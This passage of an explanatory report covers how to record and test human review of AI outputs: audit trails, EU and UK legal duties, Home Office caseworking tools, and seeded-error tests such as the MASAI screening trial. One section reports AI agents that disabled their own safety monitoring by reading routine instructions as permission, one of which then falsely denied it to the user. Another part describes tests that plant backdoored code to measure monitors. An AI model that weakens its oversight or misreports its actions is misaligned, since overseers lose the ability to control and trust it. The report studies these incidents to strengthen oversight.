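| Reason | "The key now uses the refund number, so partial refunds get different keys." | Whether the stated fact is true |
| What the approval covers | Adding version 2 to the main code, and nothing else | Whether later actions stayed within the approval |

For the first item, Shahid and colleagues use a content hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one character. Their protocol keeps each decision in a log that participants can add to but can't edit, and it can attach a digital signature. Years later, an auditor can establish which account approved which version, but not whether the person using the account had read it.

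The record of what was on the screen matters most after something goes wrong, because it shows whether the reviewer missed evidence of a fault that was in plain view or whether that evidence was buried in a log or absent. In the latter case, much of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the packet, so the record gives reviewers some protection against the unfair blame that Elish describes. Screenshots of every case would take up a lot of storage and create extra copies of private data, so a team might instead keep the version of the display template and a reference to the data that filled it.

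The record should also include the standard the reviewer applied. *Spatial Action Review* stores each decision with the pass threshold in force at the time. By default, an image region passes if the model marked at least half of its mitochondria, but the supervisor can change that threshold. A region with three of its five mitochondria marked passes at 50% but fails at 80%. If the laboratory raised the threshold in June without having stored the old one, a correct acceptance from March would look like a mistake.

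The same tool's results show why "accepted" is too vague a record. In 27.4% of the 541 regions, the model answered the question correctly but its marks failed the check. An auditor who finds only "accepted" for one of these regions can't tell whether the scientist approved the answer, the marks or both.

Opening and closing times show the longest a reviewer could have spent reading a document. If it was open for 27 minutes, the reviewer may have read it for only two. Very short times are more informative, as are impossible patterns, such as one person approving 50 long documents in the last ten minutes of a shift.

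### The duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for logs and for human oversight. Both apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and migration.

Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to provide competent human oversight and keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*.

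These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A company could keep every log the EU AI Act requires and still have little evidence about its reviewers. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. For other high-risk systems, the Act requires logging of events that help to trace risks and monitor the system. It doesn't expressly require the log to include the reviewer's decision, the reason for it or the time spent.

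The six-month minimum may also be too short. Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test was seven months old when an independent reviewer overturned Cigna's denial. The Act doesn't cover that American case, but a European company that deleted its logs after six months could lose the evidence before a similar appeal ended. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so six months won't always be enough to comply. But under data protection law, organizations may not keep personal data longer than they need it.

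IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against treating an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It wants them to document a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, where a case goes next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. These documents would show that someone was in a position to intervene, but not that the person catches errors. The Act sets no maximum miss rate and no method for measuring one.

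### The duty to show that a person really decided

Data protection law addresses the quality of the review more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines, a decision with only token human involvement still falls under this rule. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also tell organizations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

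In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employee's signature on the loan refusal may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction on automated decisions.

Britain put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into law in 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, had already stated in its guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely accept an AI system's output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it. The ICO also advises organizations to analyze how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject the output.

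Under that guidance, the organization has to show that its reviewers looked at the AI's output, which a duty to keep logs doesn't require. A high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show whether they did, as with Claude Code's permission prompts, so the organization needs other evidence.

Auditors of American listed companies have worked for about two decades under a more exacting rule, their regulator's documentation standard, AS 1215 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Anyone who adds a document after the file closes must give a name, a date and a reason.

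A team could use the test in AS 1215 for its own review records, although the standard doesn't cover reviews of AI output in general. The team would give a record to a qualified colleague from outside the team and ask what the reviewer had checked. If the colleague can't tell, the record needs more detail.

In auditing, too, a recorded sign-off can hide a missing or inadequate review. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff at the audit firm BF Borgers had copied old working papers and changed the dates. The files falsely showed that the lead partner and a second reviewer had approved the work. Fraud on that scale is unusual. More worryingly, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditors had not obtained enough evidence for their opinion. The rules require a second reviewer to approve each of these audits, so nearly all of them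 presumably had that approval. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

The inspectors could find those gaps partly because they had files that let them compare the approval with the work behind it. The best argument for detailed records is that they let someone else discover that reviewers had approved weak audits, even though they didn't prevent the approvals.

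### Unequal paperwork at the Home Office

A form can also influence the decision it documents. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends the next action for a caseworker to consider.

In November 2024, The Guardian described training manuals that campaigners had obtained from the department. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to explain why in writing and tick boxes for the reasons, while those who accepted one only had to click a button and confirm that other systems were up to date.

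According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. The department encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because a caseworker still has to enter it in another system. The department also says that IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

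Even if all these safeguards are real, the extra work of rejecting a recommendation would still favor acceptance. Suppose an acceptance takes one minute and a rejection with its explanation takes four. A caseworker who doubts 20 of the day's 100 recommendations needs an extra hour to reject them, which can discourage rejections even if nobody sets a target.

The resulting records show an auditor why officials disagreed with the tool, but not whether they considered a recommendation before accepting it. The Home Office told the ICO that it checks IPIC every year using a random sample of data from a feature or rule. As described, this checks the tool's rules and could miss a caseworker who accepts every recommendation.

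It is sensible to ask officials to explain why they reject the tool's recommendations, because developers can learn from the explanations which rules need fixing. Requiring an explanation for every acceptance too would make accepting and rejecting closer to equal effort, but officials might just write "agree with recommendation". The Home Office could instead have the software select a random tenth of cases in advance and require a reason in those cases, whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation. Or it could require a reason, again for both acceptances and rejections, whenever a wrong decision would seriously harm the person.

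The ICO accepted the department's description of IPIC while deciding whether the department could keep parts of the manuals secret, not while auditing decisions about migrants. In August 2025, the campaign group Privacy International (2025) complained to the ICO that IPIC and a second tool lacked adequate human review. The second tool recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the group also objected to "design nudges" that encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

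According to Home Office figures in the same article, the second tool was used for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days of 2023, or about 21 a day. Without the number of officials and the time each review took, that could mean a large team worked carefully or one person clicked through the reviews in a few minutes a day. Opening and closing times for each review would resolve much of this uncertainty. Acceptance rates before and after a change to the form would too, but nobody appears to have published those rates.

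### What exactly the person approved

Even a careful approval can cause trouble if nobody writes down its limits. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later falsely told the user it had not done so.

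The people who gave those instructions were presumably not thinking about monitoring. OpenAI said the behavior might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Whatever the cause, the agents treated instructions about something else as permission. Anthropic's automated classifier made a related mistake when it treated users as having consented to actions they had never mentioned.

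An approval of the refund fix could be stretched in the same way. Suppose the engineer adds the comment "get this finished by Friday". The existing test of currency rounding fails with or without the change, and an agent might decide that finishing the work includes deleting that test. A written scope would rule this out:

- **Action:** add version 2 of the refund fix to the main code.
- **Condition:** don't release it to customers until the provider test passes.
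- **Excluded:** changes to tests, retry settings, access rights or monitoring.
- **Expiry:** Friday at 17:00, or as soon as anyone changes the code.

Because no engineer can list everything an agent shouldn't do, a standing rule for the few things that matter most would be more practical. An agent could then change monitoring, access rights or logs only with a separate approval that names the change, and it could never infer that permission from a general instruction.

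A written scope might not have stopped the agents in OpenAI's incidents, which had already considered the safeguards and gone ahead. Software has to enforce the limits, for example by denying the agent access to the monitoring settings. The written scope defines the limits for the software to enforce, and an auditor can later use it to establish that nobody authorized the change. The false denial shows why the account of what the agent did has to come from a log the agent can't edit.

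### Whether written reasons show independent thought

A written reason is weaker evidence that someone thought about a case than it seems, because people can sincerely justify decisions they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In some rounds they used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they often explained the choice fluently, and some cited features that only the rejected face had.

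The experiment fits the results of Anthropic's trial, where most analysts gave the agent's arguments as their own reasons and few mentioned the agent. But participants in the experiment were choosing faces, which is a matter of taste, while a payments engineer can point to facts.

There are three common ways to record how a reviewer reached a decision:

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead |
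|---|---|---|
| Free text | A fact about the case that the AI's output did not contain | The reviewer can paste a stock sentence, repeat the AI's argument or have an AI write the reason |
| Fixed reason codes | Patterns across many decisions, such as one rule that officials keep rejecting because addresses are out of date | Reviewers may pick the first plausible code, and the list may lack the real reason |
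| Automatic logs | Which documents the reviewer opened, in what order and for how long | An open document may go unread, and the log misses phone calls, paper files and what the reviewer already knew |

Fixed codes are quick to enter and easy to count, which makes them useful for improving the AI system. They are weak evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a particular case, since choosing "evidence sufficient" from a menu takes a second. Free text takes longer to write and can contain much more, but its length is little evidence of careful review now that an AI can write a convincing paragraph about any case.

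Software can compare a reviewer's free-text reason with the AI's explanation and with the reviewer's earlier entries. If a reviewer has used the same sentence 400 times, someone should investigate. Similarity to the AI's explanation is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who has checked a good explanation may have nothing to add.

Automatic logs depend less on the reviewer's memory and honesty, but they are better at ruling out a proper review than at confirming one. If a doctor never opened the patient's record, the doctor almost certainly didn't check the claim against it. But a record that was open for five minutes doesn't show that the doctor read it, because the doctor may have been on the phone. Reviewers who know that a manager watches these times can also learn to leave windows open, so requiring a minimum reading time could make the logged times less reliable.

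A reason and a log are more convincing together. In van Terheyden's case, the form could have required the doctor to name one fact from the medical record that supported the decision, and the log could have recorded whether the doctor opened that record first. A doctor could still search for a convenient fact and ignore the rest. But "no deficiency found" would have been a specific statement that anyone with the test result could prove false.

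## How handoff designs are tested against operational data

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and two reviewers each override 50 outputs, one may have corrected every error while the other overrode only correct outputs. The second reviewer would leave 100 wrong results, twice as many as with no review.

A log of decisions doesn't show which outputs were wrong, so it can't be used to tell these two people apart. Log analysis is still the cheapest test, and it works well for anything the software can count, such as waiting times or approvals without a comment. He and colleagues' study of pull requests is an example. Logs can also sometimes prove that review is bad. If a team knows from another source that about 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and its reviewers override only ten, they must be missing at least 40. But to learn whether the reviewers overrode the right outputs, the team needs a way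 to establish which outputs were wrong that doesn't depend on the review.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision

In a blind second review, another qualified person judges a case without seeing what the first reviewer decided. If the two disagree, a third person can settle it.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 faults in a batch and the second finds 25, including 20 that the first also found. The first caught 20 of the second's 25, which suggests that the first reviewer misses about 20% of faults. If 30 faults are 80% of the total, the batch contains 37 or 38. Together the reviewers found 35, so they probably missed two or three.

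This estimate is too low if the same faults are hard for both reviewers to find, as they often are. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study in which an AI system read each scan before a person did. The AI had also missed 32 of the 45 cancers that the person missed.

High agreement can also mean very little. Jarmak points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time. In another example, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree on 90%, but two people who each failed a tenth of the items at random would agree on 82% on average. Kappa, a common statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved. Here that is 8 of 18 points, or 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90%.

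Rare faults make small random samples unreliable. If 20 in every 1,000 outputs are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead suggests taking 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items, then weighting the results by how common each type is. If the first reviewer was wrong on two routine, ten borderline and 16 defective items, the error rate in the sample is 23%. But if 95% of real cases are routine, 3% borderline and 2% defective, the weighted error rate is only about 6%. The team can build such a sample only from cases it has already sorted, for instance by risk score or by defects found later.

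A second reviewer who gets the same packet can make the same mistake as the first. If the refund packet had left out how the key is built, a second engineer would probably have approved the change too. Some second reviews should therefore start from the underlying records.

### Waiting to see what happens

A team can also link each decision to what happened afterwards, such as a customer complaint, a reversed code change or a later diagnosis. Outcomes are the most convincing evidence because they don't depend on another reviewer's opinion. But they often arrive late, and someone has to notice them. A customer may complain about a refund that is too small but probably won't report one that is too large.

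Outcomes are also missing for many of the cases that reviewers stopped. If a reviewer refuses a refund as fraudulent, the retailer may never learn whether the customer was honest. A team that looks only at approved refunds can estimate how many fraudulent ones got through. To estimate how many legitimate requests its reviewers refused, it would have to investigate a sample of the refusals.

### Planting errors on purpose

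With seeded errors, the team doesn't have to wait to learn the right answer. It places known errors among real cases and counts how many the reviewers miss. The study in which doctors missed most of the errors planted in draft replies used this method in a simulation. Seeding errors in real work is harder because the reviewers mustn't recognize the test and the errors mustn't cause harm.

For years, US airports have tested whether screeners spot a fictional gun or explosive that software projects onto the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, managers check each screener's results monthly and send anyone who falls below a target for more training. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, may replace an image that nearly everyone spots with a harder one. It also reassesses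 images that many screeners miss, in case they are unrealistically difficult. These changes keep the test useful, but they can move the average score even when the screeners' skill hasn't changed.

The program's data had large gaps. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no results. TSA had switched off the projections on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible, and some older machines couldn't send their results automatically. GAO later marked its recommendation to collect complete data as implemented.

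TSA also has people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. Local staff organized most of these tests until 2015, when a contractor repeated them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and staff at a smaller airport told GAO they struggled to find testers their screeners wouldn't recognize. People from outside the team being tested should therefore run seeded tests.

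In a related check, clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, as Pistillo and colleagues note. For most tests, the rules require five samples three times a year, and a laboratory passes a round if it gets at least four right. Staff usually know which samples are part of the check, so it measures what they can do when they are paying attention. Because each round has only five samples, a laboratory that gets 10% of its results wrong would still pass 92% of the time.

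In the most careful example, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. They gave each one a fictitious name and a matching history. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted, and none reported recognizing one. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, the researchers revealed that it was planted, so nobody called in a fictitious patient. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers.

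Some of those cancers came from earlier scans that a radiologist had read as normal, although the tumor was visible in hindsight. Past misses like these make good seeds because reviewers have already let them through, whereas a team inventing faults will choose ones it already knows to look for. For AI output, a team can take errors that were discovered late and recreate them in new cases. Software must then intercept every seed that a reviewer approves before it triggers a refund or is merged into the main code.

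A miss rate measured with seeded errors is always an estimate. If reviewers miss 12 of 60 seeded errors, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32% (the 95% interval).

| Seeded errors | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| 60 | 12 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| 240 | 48 | 20% | 15% to 25% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 18% to 23% |

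Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many seeded faults. The interval accounts only for chance. If the seeded faults are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate the share of real faults that reviewers catch, and a larger test will narrow the interval without correcting that error.

### Why frequent seeding flatters a review

Planting more errors produces results sooner, but it also changes how people search. People miss more faults when faults are rare, as in Jeremy Wolfe's 2005 search experiment, and psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and Evans later looked for it in professionals. In a hospital test, 14 radiologists read 100 mammograms as part of their normal work. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in normal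 work. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

The radiologists knew the later session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference between it and the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Whatever the cause, a company that tests its reviewers on a batch full of errors could report a miss rate of 12% when the rate in daily work is 30%.

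Part of the effect is a change in how willing people are to report a fault. Chen and Howe (2016) tested this in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* with young adults who searched simple images for a target. In one condition, 4% of the images had a target, and in the other, added images raised the share to 44%, and the participants knew why. With more targets, they found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without didn't clearly improve. A seeded test that counted only misses would have shown the gain but not the extra false alarms. In the first experiment, participants also searched longer before giving up when there were more targets, averaging 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5.

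The type of seeded fault matters as well as the number. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at spotting items that almost never appeared. If a company seeds only wrong refund amounts, its reviewers may get better at catching those while remaining bad at spotting stolen accounts.

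Seeded faults have to be scarce, which makes the test slow. Suppose 0.5% of outputs are faulty. Adding one seeded fault for every 200 outputs raises the faulty share to about 1%, but collecting 60 seeded faults then takes 12,000 outputs. Adding one for every ten takes only 600 outputs but raises the share to almost 10%. Evans and colleagues used the slower approach, and their planted cases raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%.

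A team could instead seed heavily to keep its reviewers alert. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners spotted more weapons after a run of bags where weapons were common, even once weapons had become rare again. A team that seeds heavily has to keep doing so, because the miss rate it measured applies to review with frequent seeds.

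### The miss rate of the whole chain

As calculated earlier, a monitor that catches 90% of faults and a reviewer who catches 80% of those it passes on together miss 28%. In a real chain, faults can also escape before the monitor and after the reviewer. Suppose a team plants 1,000 faults across all its agents' work:

| Step | Share that passes this step | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers that part of the work | 75% | 750 |
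| The monitor flags the fault | 90% | 675 |
| The reviewer recognizes it | 80% | 540 |
| Someone stops the agent before the damage is done | 90% | 486 |

More than half the faults cause damage, even though no single step looks terrible. The table also shows where to spend money. Perfect reviewers would raise the final number of faults stopped in time from 486 to about 608, while full monitoring coverage would raise it to 648.

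Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of agents at AI laboratories. This would measure most of the chain, because they would plant flaws even in the parts of the work that monitors don't cover. For decisions that companies reserve for people, such as releasing a model, they would plant flawed proposals and count how many the decision-makers override.

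Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, tested two automated monitors, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex auto-review, by inserting failures of varying severity into real agent runs to see which ones they missed. Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for the human reviewers behind such monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the people tested were paid testers answering permission prompts, not the staff who read flagged transcripts.

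Such a test would be slow at the last step. If one of the about 50 transcripts that people at Anthropic read each week were a seed, collecting 60 results would take more than a year. If the company planted seeds only at the start, the automated filters might remove nearly all of them before they reached a person. The company would then learn something important about the chain but almost nothing about the reviewers. It would need two sets of seeds, one planted in the agents' work and another placed directly in the reviewers' queue.

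Pistillo and colleagues also warn that these tests probably overstate detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one.

### Comparing an old design with a new one

Seeded errors can show how well one design works. To find out whether a change improved it, the easiest method is to compare results from before and after. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that with AI support in Danish screening, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Newer equipment or a different mix of women could also have contributed to these improvements.

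A staggered introduction helps to rule out such explanations. If six teams review refunds, two can switch to the new design in March, two in April and two in May, in random order. In March, evaluators compare the two teams that have switched with the four that haven't. A rush of holiday returns affects all six teams, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of the design. If managers let the keenest teams switch first, the comparison mostly measures how those teams differ from the rest. Even with a random order, six teams is a small sample, and reviewers who switch early may perform differently simply because the design is new.

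In a randomized trial, each case, reviewer or session is assigned at random to one of two designs, and both designs run at the same time. With enough cases, the two groups should differ only in the design. However, a reviewer who learns in one session to judge cases before seeing the AI output may carry the habit into a session with the other design, which makes the designs look more alike than they are. A trial large enough to show a difference in ordinary errors can also be far too small to show a difference in rare disasters.

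### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best example of a full test of a changed handoff is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) described its design and the first results for all participants in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

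In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid the marks at first, and the radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

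The researchers showed radiologists the scores to make deliberate use of the prevalence effect. They wanted radiologists to be readier to suspect cancer in high-risk scans and slower to raise a false alarm in low-risk ones. The radiologists didn't simply obey the AI. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

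| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44.2% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 95% interval for the increase in cancers found runs from 9% to 51%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

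The interval cancer rate in the last row took longer to measure. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that a doctor diagnoses before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate is the trial's main outcome because it counts cancers the readers may have missed. Three years after the last woman joined, Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

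Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new design if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The design passed because the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the trial didn't establish a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

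The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have been diagnosed within two years. Many may be cancers that the next screening would have found when they were larger, and finding those earlier would be a benefit. Others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring, but longer follow-up is needed to show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

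MASAI tested all parts of its handoff together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the risk scores, the marks or the delay before the marks appeared. It used one AI system, one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. Other handoffs have given different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by about 4%, and a Korean study in which single readers had AI support and detection rose by 13.8%. The review averages the three results but advises against using the average, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

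Several features of the trial would suit tests in other kinds of work. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so the better readers couldn't end up reading mostly for one group. When the AI software failed on 342 scans, two radiologists read them in the usual way, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group. Tests of other designs should also include the cases where the design breaks down. The researchers also ran a safety check partway through. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it covered the first 80,033 women and found no sign that detection had fallen.

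### A test plan for refund decisions

Suppose a retailer's AI system proposes a decision on each refund request, 400 proposals a day go to ten reviewers, and about 2% of the proposals are wrong. The retailer wants to know whether reviewers would catch more errors if they recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's. A real retailer should write down its own numbers before the test starts, so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the result.

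| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Run the current design for four weeks with four seeded errors a day, taken from past mistakes. |
| Change | Reviewers record "pay", "refuse" or "unsure" before the AI's proposal appears. Nothing else changes. |
| Assignment | Software picks the design at random for each reviewer's half-day session. |
| Main measure | The share of seeded errors that reviewers approve. |
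| Other measures | Sound proposals rejected, review time, cases that wait over four hours, and complaints or reversals within 60 days. |
| Sample size | 200 seeded errors under each design, which takes 20 weeks. |
| Stop at once | A seeded error pays out real money, or reviewers learn which cases are seeded. |
| Revert early | Over 10% of cases wait more than four hours on three days in a row, or the new design is clearly worse at the halfway check. |
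| Adopt | The miss rate falls by more than chance would explain, and reviewers reject at most one more sound proposal in every 100. |

If reviewers miss 16 of the 80 seeds in the baseline, the miss rate is 20%, with an interval of about 13% to 30%. That is precise enough to check whether the test's sample size is sensible. With 200 seeds per design, the retailer would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 seeds per design and almost two years. If the retailer would value a gain that small, it has to use more seeds, run a longer test or accept more uncertainty.

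To estimate how many sound proposals reviewers reject, which seeded errors can't show, two senior colleagues could judge a random 200 rejections from each design without knowing which design each came from. The check is needed because asking reviewers to judge first may simply make them more suspicious, as the extra targets did in Chen and Howe's experiment.

The halfway check needs a stricter standard than the final one, because checking twice raises the chance of a false alarm. One reasonable rule is to revert to the old design only if a difference as large as the one observed would arise by luck less than once in 200 trials. With 100 seeds per design, that would be about 39 misses under the new design against 20 under the old. Someone outside the review team should do the check and tell the reviewers nothing unless the test has to stop.

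The retailer should tell reviewers that seeding takes place and shouldn't use the results to rank them. Each of the ten reviewers would see about 40 seeds during the trial. A reviewer who misses eight has a measured miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could be from about 10% to 35%. Reviewers who fear a bad score could also protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

This plan would not work for the payments engineer, who gets about 40 code changes a week. At two seeds a week, reaching 400 would take nearly four years. The engineer's team could instead have several engineers review a set of old changes with known faults, half under each design, in a few separate sessions. Faults would be much more common than in real work, so the engineers would be more alert and both miss rates would be too low. But the comparison between the designs could still be useful, as long as the extra alertness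 helps both about equally.

If the retailer adopts the new design, it should keep planting about one error a day. A new version of the AI model will probably make different mistakes, so the team would have to collect new errors to plant and measure the miss rate again.
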